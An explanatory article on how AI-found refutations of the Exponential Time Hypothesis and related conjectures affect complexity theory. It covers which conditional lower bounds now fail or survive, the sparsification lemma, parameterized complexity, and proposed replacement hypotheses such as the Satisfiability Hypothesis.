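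In 2022 Fortnow argued that machine learning was leading to "Optiland", a world with the benefits of P = NP in which cryptography still works. He thought it would be a long time before an AI system could take one of his papers, fill in the details of the informal proofs and verify them. He now writes that he failed to imagine AI models finding the proofs themselves within five years. He also asks what you could do with P = NP, outside of breaking codes, that you can't do today by other means.

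If P = NP, an efficient algorithm would be guaranteed to find a short proof whenever one exists and to report when there is none. AI systems offer no such guarantee, so when one fails, nobody learns whether a short proof exists. Fortnow himself had pointed out in October that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it was given.

Four days later Gasarch announced the book that Fortnow had called badly timed. His post, *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is a comic dialogue between "Lance" and "Bill". The book, *Computational Intractability: A Guide to Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, is a sequel to Michael Garey and David Johnson's standard 1979 work on NP-completeness. It runs to more than 500 pages, and "Lance" counts the three chapters on ETH, 3SUM and APSP as obsolete. The chapter on the Unique Games Conjecture needs a new title because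 the conjecture is now a theorem. Much of the rest covers NP-completeness, including that of Super Mario Brothers, and problems that no algorithm can solve. An anonymous commenter wrote that the authors just need a second edition.

### Theorists outside the blog

Sébastien Bubeck called the refutation the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, according to 凤凰网. The Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck* lists him as a member of OpenAI's technical staff and a former vice-president for AI at Microsoft. He was therefore praising his own employer's result, which is a reason to give his enthusiasm less weight, though not to ignore it.

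Shiva Kintali, who wrote one of the first simplified proofs, has a more distant commercial connection. 凤凰网 identifies him as a senior AI architect at Nvidia, which sells chips to AI companies. His version shortened the proof from more than 60 pages to 22 and added worked examples. Readers can check a proof themselves, so his employer matters much less than Bubeck's does when judging a remark about surprise.

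Bart Jansen, of Eindhoven University of Technology, was uneasy. According to 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, he said the recent run of results makes one think about the future of mathematics, algorithms and academia as a whole. The article also calls the refutation an important step toward settling P versus NP. That assessment is generous, because the running time is still far from polynomial.

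Scott Aaronson, of the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a good deal in November about AI proofs in general. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI for two years until 2024. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, he mentions that he is about to leave for a workshop at OpenAI on the future of mathematics and theory, and judges that research in the style he has known is in its last year.

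His standard for believing such proofs loosened during the month. On 8 November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted an AI proof of a conjecture he had co-written in 2009 because it had a Lean version and human experts had reviewed and understood it. By 25 November he was assuming that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he hears otherwise, even if people need years to understand it. He was impatient with critics who focus on small differences between a Lean proof and the printed one.

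That rule applies to both ETH papers. OpenAI's paper has such a difference, since the bound in its Lean version is slightly weaker. Aaronson's impatience is justified here, but someone had to read the formal statement to know that the difference was harmless.

Aaronson and Fortnow disagree most about P versus NP. On 4 November, Fortnow still believed that settling the question requires new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Three weeks later, Aaronson felt for the first time that "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far".

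In the meantime, OpenAI and Anthropic had both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI had proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at least 9/4. These results are lower bounds, which rule out every fast algorithm of a certain kind, whereas the refutations of ETH, 3SUM and APSP each only had to present one. Aaronson had never expected proving a lower bound above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, so when OpenAI proved one, he changed his mind about P ≠ NP. The strength of his reasoning depends on whether the two problems were similarly hard, and his expectation that they were is the same sort of intuition that had just proved wrong about ETH.

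## Which results that assumed the hypothesis still stand?

"If ETH is true, Traveling Salesman takes exponential time" is still a theorem. Now that ETH has been refuted, we can't use it to determine how long Traveling Salesman takes, but the answer may still be exponential time. Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity on 28 October 2026 that the failure of ETH and SETH "doesn't mean their implications are false". The next day *WIRED* ran a headline that called decades of computer science research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues quote it and disagree, for the reason Fortnow gave.

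Some of the old lower bounds are false, while others have only lost their support. Theorists proved each bound by reducing 3-SAT to another problem. A reduction in the opposite direction, from that problem to k-SAT for some fixed k, can show that the bound is false. If the reduction creates at most a constant times n variables for an input of size n, the new algorithm solves the problem in subexponential time.

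| Lower bound | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clique, Vertex Cover and three-colouring take time 2^(Ω(n)) on n vertices | ETH | false |
| Clique takes time 2^(Ω(√e)) on e edges | ETH | false |
| No algorithm finds a clique of k vertices in time f(k)·n^(o(k)) | ETH | open |
| Subset Sum with n numbers and Traveling Salesman with n cities take time 2^(Ω(n)) | ETH | open |
| Orthogonal Vectors takes nearly N² steps on N vectors | SETH | open |

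### Bounds that are now false

Three-colouring is the simplest case. Give each vertex of the graph three variables, "red", "green" and "blue". One condition per vertex requires at least one of them to be true, and three conditions per edge prevent its two ends from sharing a colour. A graph with n vertices therefore needs 3n variables, however many edges it has. An exponent that is a shrinking fraction of 3n is also a shrinking fraction of n, so three-colouring takes subexponential time.

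Clique needs a little more work because the formula has to count the chosen vertices. One variable per vertex records whether the vertex is in the clique, and a condition for each pair without an edge forbids choosing both. The formula must also require at least k chosen vertices, and it can count them with full adders, the basic parts of an adding circuit. A full adder takes three bits and writes their sum as two bits. Each adder reduces the number of bits by one, so about n adders turn n bits into a total in binary. Their outputs need about 2n new variables, and comparing the total with k takes roughly log n more. Clique on 1,000 vertices therefore becomes a formula with about 3,000 variables and at most four variables per condition, which OpenAI's theorem covers.

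The bound in terms of edges fails too. Any graph with e edges has a vertex with at most √(2e) neighbours. An algorithm can search that vertex's neighbours, remove the vertex, and repeat on the remaining graph. These searches are enough because, when the algorithm reaches the first vertex of any clique, the rest of the clique is still among its neighbours. In a graph with 5,000 edges, each search covers at most 100 vertices. Each search takes time subexponential in √e, and there is only one per vertex.

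In 2001, Impagliazzo, Paturi and Zane proved that 3-SAT is complete under subexponential reductions for a whole class of such problems, called SNP. Each SNP problem asks for a labelling of some objects in which every small group of objects passes a fixed test. In three-colouring, for example, the objects are vertices and the test looks at two at a time. The reductions may take time 2^(δn) for any small δ and produce many formulas, as long as each has at most a constant times n variables. *Genesis of ETH and SETH* (Paturi, 2018) presents the completeness result as part of the background to both hypotheses. The result used to count as evidence for ETH, but since ETH is false, it gives subexponential algorithms for every problem in SNP.

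Vertex Cover also has an algorithm that is subexponential in k, the size of the cover we want. A standard preprocessing step shrinks the graph to at most 2k vertices, and a formula with a constant times k variables can then encode the problem.

### The sparsification lemma in reductions

The reduction from 3-SAT to Clique makes up to three vertices per condition. A formula with n variables can have about n³ different conditions (more than a billion when n is 1,000), so the graph could also have about n³ vertices. For a graph with N vertices, n would then be only about N^(1/3), and ETH would have given Clique a lower bound of 2^(Ω(N^(1/3))) instead of 2^(Ω(N)).

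The sparsification lemma fixes this by replacing a dense formula with a limited number of sparse ones. Its algorithm looks for a variable or pair of variables that many conditions share. Suppose 1,000 conditions have the form "x or y or z", with the same x but different y and z each time. If x is true, all 1,000 are met and disappear. If x is false, each shrinks to "y or z". The algorithm follows both cases and repeats the step until no variable or pair is in too many conditions of the same length. Each remaining formula then has at most a constant times n conditions.

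Each step splits into two cases, but the process produces far fewer than 2^n formulas, because shrinking 1,000 conditions at once is so much progress that it can happen only rarely along any one path. If a path has n steps and at most n/100 of them shrink conditions, there are about 2^(0.08n) possible paths. Raising the threshold for "many" lowers the 0.08 but leaves more conditions in each final formula.

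The lemma does not depend on ETH, so it remains true. Theorists have since used a modified form of it to support new hypotheses.

### Cliques of a given size

The hypothesis implied that no algorithm can find k vertices that are all joined to each other in f(k)·n^(o(k)) time, and nobody has refuted this bound. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the new algorithms are not known to give such a running time.

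They almost apply. Naming the k vertices in binary takes k log n variables. With n = 1,024 and k = 5, that is 50 variables, whose 2^50 settings correspond to the n^k ways of choosing five vertices in order. If the exponent in the running time were a shrinking fraction of k log n, the running time would be n^(o(k)).

The conditions are too long for OpenAI's theorem, which requires a fixed limit on their length. A condition that forbids two particular vertices with no edge between them has to include every bit of both names, which takes 20 variables in this example and 2 log n in general. Splitting a condition of 20 variables into short ones adds 17 new variables. If half of all pairs have no edge, there are more than five million such conditions, so the formula grows from 50 variables to about 89 million.

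This example is central to parameterized complexity, which studies how running time depends on a second number, such as the clique size k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if an algorithm solves it in time F(k)·n^c, where c doesn't depend on k. The class W[1] contains the problems that reduce to Clique without letting the parameter grow with n. Molter (2026) explains in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* that this field relies on the assumption that the two classes differ, as the rest of complexity theory relies on P ≠ NP.

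ETH implied FPT ≠ W[1], but its failure doesn't imply that the classes are equal. It does imply that FPT equals M[1], a class theorists defined through miniature versions of problems. In miniature 3-SAT, the formula has about k log n variables, where n is the length of an input that may include padding. Trying every setting of the variables takes n^k steps. Once n is large enough for a given k, the new algorithm's exponent is at most 1/k of the number of variables, so it takes about 2^(log n) = n steps. For smaller n, a function of k alone bounds the number of steps. Miniature 3-SAT is therefore in FPT, and since it is complete for M[1], every other problem in M[1] is in FPT too.

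This argument requires a way to compute how large n must be, which the explicit running time provides. M[1] is contained in W[1], but nobody has shown that the two are equal, so FPT ≠ W[1] remains open. Theorists had also asked whether FPT ≠ W[1] implies ETH. Because ETH is false, a proof of that implication would now show that FPT = W[1], and therefore that Clique is in FPT.

Molter replaces ETH with the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Pilipczuk (2017), in *ETH and SETH lower bounds*, told a summer school that this assumption seemed too weak to separate running times such as 2^(O(√k)) and 2^(O(k)). Molter shows that it can for many problems, using a calculation much like the one for M[1]. One example is Independent Set, the problem of finding a large set of vertices with no edges between them, on graphs of treewidth t, which measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A known reduction turns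 the search for a k-clique into an instance of this problem where t is at most g(k)·log n for some function g. An algorithm with an exponent below t/g(k) would then add only a factor of n to the running time and put Clique in FPT.

Molter recovers some bounds from published reductions and proves seven new ones. In six of the new bounds, the exponent has the same form as under ETH, and in the seventh it is smaller by a logarithmic factor. Most of the recovered bounds rule out only algorithms for which we can compute when each saving begins. This restriction is mild because published algorithms normally have explicit running times.

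### Orthogonal Vectors

Whether Orthogonal Vectors requires nearly N² steps is also open. According to Chukhin, the best algorithm for vectors with c log N coordinates takes about N^(2−1/O(log c)) steps. Ryan Williams, Amir Abboud and Huacheng Yu found it in 2015. Its saving over N² steps disappears as c grows, so it does not contradict Fortnow's version of the bound, in which the number of coordinates grows faster than log N.

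The new k-SAT algorithms don't help with this problem. A formula needs only 2 log N variables to represent a choice of two vectors, but it must also encode the lookup of their coordinates in a table of N vectors. A direct translation uses at least about N more variables for the lookup, and even a subexponential algorithm would then need far more than N² steps.

A weaker version of the bound also keeps some support. The reduction from k-SAT gives each vector one coordinate per condition, and it also works when conditions have unlimited length. In 2016, Paturi, Holger Dell and others proposed the hypothesis that no algorithm solves satisfiability with conditions of unlimited length in time 2^((1−ε)n)·m^(O(1)), where m is the number of conditions. Brunner and colleagues report that it remains open. If it is true, no algorithm solves Orthogonal Vectors in time N^(2−ε)·d^(O(1)), where d is the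 number of coordinates. Fortnow's version of the bound concerns much shorter vectors. Deriving it from SETH required sparsification, and no suitable sparsification lemma is known for conditions of unlimited length.

The same hypothesis supports well-known lower bounds for graphs of small treewidth. *Known Algorithms on Graphs of Bounded Treewidth are Probably Optimal* (Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh, 2018) proves, for example, that under this hypothesis Independent Set has no algorithm whose running time has a factor of (2 − ε)^t, where t is the treewidth. The paper presents these bounds as consequences of SETH, but the assumption it states is about satisfiability with clauses of any length. That assumption is weaker than SETH and nobody has refuted it, so the "probably" in the title still has a basis.

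One treewidth bound already had support from outside satisfiability before the refutation. *k-Sum Hardness Implies tw-SETH* (Lampis, June 2026) showed that a 3-SAT algorithm whose running time grows with the treewidth t by a factor of only (2 − ε)^t would, for large k, give a much faster algorithm for k-SUM, the problem of finding k numbers that add up to zero. The November refutation of the usual k-SUM conjecture covers only odd k, so the argument can still assume the conjecture for even k.

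### Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman

Fortnow gives the best known running times as roughly 2^(n/2) for Subset Sum and 2^n for Traveling Salesman. The Subset Sum algorithm splits the n numbers in half, lists the 2^(n/2) possible totals of each half, sorts them, and looks for one total from each half that together add up to the target.

To write the same problem as a formula, we need 100 variables to record which numbers we choose. The formula also has to add them up. Hard cases have numbers about as many bits long as there are numbers, so take 100 bits each. Adding one more number to a running total takes an adder for each of the 100 bits, and every adder needs one variable for its sum and one for its carry. The first number needs no addition, so the count is

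100 + 99 × 100 × 2 = 19,900.

In general there are about 2n² variables. The new algorithm would beat 2^(n/2) only if its exponent were a fraction of that number smaller than 1/(4n). The fraction is log log n / √log n, which falls more slowly than any negative power of n, so the algorithm doesn't beat 2^(n/2) for large n.

For Traveling Salesman with 20 cities, a formula with one variable for each pair of city and position has 400 variables. Writing the city at each position in binary would reduce this to 5 × 20 = 100, not counting any needed to check distances. Any formula whose variables spell out the order needs at least 61, because there are 20! ≈ 2^61 orders. The standard algorithm stores the shortest route for each set of cities and each possible last city, which is about 21 million entries.

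For n cities, the compact version has at least about n log n variables. The new algorithm divides the exponent by only √log n / log log n, which leaves about n·√log n·log log n, more than n. This encoding would help only if a 3-SAT algorithm reduced the exponent by more than a factor of log n.

The refutation has therefore produced no faster algorithm for these two problems, but it has removed the argument from ETH that no subexponential one exists. Pilipczuk had used Hamiltonian Cycle, a close relative of Traveling Salesman, to explain why theorists wanted ETH. The problem is to find a tour that visits every vertex of a graph once. The task can be done in about 1.657^n steps, and Pilipczuk asked whether 2^(O(n/log n)) was possible. ETH ruled this out, but now nobody knows.

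Theorists still look for smaller bases for such problems by other means. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) uses random sampling to lower the best running time for Max Leaf Spanning Tree from about 1.8139^n to 1.6991^n. The problem is to connect all n vertices of a graph without loops so that as many as possible have only one connection. For 100 vertices, the new bound is nearly 700 times smaller.

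### Replacing ETH

On Computational Complexity, Gasarch suggested replacing ETH with the hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c), adding "Or something else like it." The new running time doesn't contradict this for any such c, because its exponent exceeds n^c for large n. For example, if c = 0.9 and n = 2^100, then n^c is 2^90. The new exponent, with its constant set to 1, is about 2^99.4, which is hundreds of times larger.

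Gasarch's hypothesis is closely connected to Fortnow's remark that 3-SAT would need a 2^(n^o(1)) algorithm before all of NP became subexponential. If the hypothesis is false, 3-SAT has a 2^(n^c) algorithm for every c above 0. Traveling Salesman translates into a 3-SAT formula with roughly n² variables, so an algorithm with c = 0.4 would solve it in about 2^(n^0.8) time, which is less than 2^n. More generally, if a problem's formula has n^a variables, choosing c = ε/a gives time 2^(n^ε), so every problem in NP would have such an algorithm for every ε above 0.

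This gives Gasarch's replacement the kind of support he had wished for ETH to have, a theorem like Cook and Levin's.

Other theorists chose a hypothesis that is stronger than Gasarch's and keeps more of the old results. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which says that no algorithm solves satisfiability for formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε above 0. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables, n, in place of L. Several people had proposed that version within days of the refutation, mostly under the name "Weak ETH". SH requires a lower bound of 2^(n^c) for every c below 1, while Gasarch's hypothesis requires it for only one c.

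Proving the equivalence took a modified sparsification lemma. The usual lemma produces 2^(δn) formulas for a fixed δ, and listing them takes longer than 2^(n^0.99) steps. In the modified lemma, δ shrinks as n grows, so there are fewer formulas, each with slightly more than a constant times n conditions. *Almost-Polynomial Ratio Almost-ETH-Hardness of Approximating Densest k-Subgraph* (Manurangsi, 2016) used this method for 3-SAT in a version revised just after the announcement. The ETH Group at UC San Diego extended it to k-SAT.

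Brunner and colleagues give a rule for converting old results. Let s be the number of variables plus conditions in a 3-SAT formula. If a polynomial-time reduction turns the formula into an input of size N ≈ s^b for another problem, SH rules out algorithms that solve that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)).

| Problem | Running time ruled out by ETH | Running time ruled out by SH |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Set, n vertices | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
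| Hamiltonian Cycle on graphs drawn without crossing edges, n vertices | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k Clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The bound in the last row does not follow from SH. In k × k Clique, the vertices form a k × k grid and the clique must contain one vertex from each row, so there are k^k = 2^(k log k) choices. ETH implied that no algorithm could do much better than trying them all, but SH would allow one that takes time 2^(O(k)). Szeider therefore proposed the old bound as a separate hypothesis. Molter reports that this hypothesis also implies the f(k)·n^(o(k)) bound for Clique, which is not known to follow from SH.

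Manurangsi's result shows why a theorist might want SH instead of Gasarch's weaker hypothesis. It shows that Densest k-Subgraph, the problem of choosing k vertices with as many edges among them as possible, is hard to approximate even roughly. The reduction from 3-SAT takes about 2^(m^(3/4)) time or more, where m is the number of conditions. If 3-SAT could be solved that fast, the argument would prove nothing, although Gasarch's hypothesis could still be true with c = 1/2. The result still holds under SH, with a somewhat weaker bound on the approximation than under ETH.

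### Relying on hypotheses again

A week later, in a post on Computational Complexity, "Bill" asks whether the defunct conjectures are still worth studying. Much of the work that used them is easy to convert. The conversion rule in the paper on SH, which Erik Demaine co-wrote, needs only the sizes of the already published reductions.

SH itself is less clearly safe. It is weaker than ETH, and the new exponent is far above n^(1−ε) for large n. But SH assumes that the known algorithms are close to the best possible. Dias and Lima proved that one form of OpenAI's method can't beat 2^(c√n), which leaves plenty of room for an improved version to refute SH. Refuting SH also wouldn't speed up all of NP, so SH lacks the kind of support that Gasarch's hypothesis has.

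Brunner and colleagues plan for that possibility in a section called "Line of Succession". If SH fails, they would assume instead that satisfiability takes time exponential in some smaller fixed power of the input length L, which is essentially Gasarch's proposal. If that fails too, they would ask whether satisfiability takes more than quasipolynomial time, meaning 2^((log L)^c) for some constant c. Last, they consider P = NP, in which case theorists could study the exponent of the polynomial.

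Relying on hypotheses about other problems has not been safe either. In November, *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted the conjecture that exhaustive search is essentially the best way to find a hyperclique, a set of vertices in which every group of h vertices is linked. Many conditional lower bounds "have now lost their basis", and known reductions turn the new algorithm into faster algorithms for several of the problems those bounds covered.

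Chukhin says the refutations "only underline the importance of unconditional lower bounds", which assume nothing. Chukhin proves one for the version of Orthogonal Vectors that chooses one vector from each of k lists. The bound applies to circuits of fixed depth, in which every path from input to output passes through at most a fixed number of gates. These circuits need at least N^(k−ε) gates when the number of coordinates in each vector is a large enough power of log N. No future algorithm can overturn that bound, but it doesn't apply to ordinary programs, which can correspond to much deeper circuits. For circuits of unlimited depth, nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs more than a linear number of gates.
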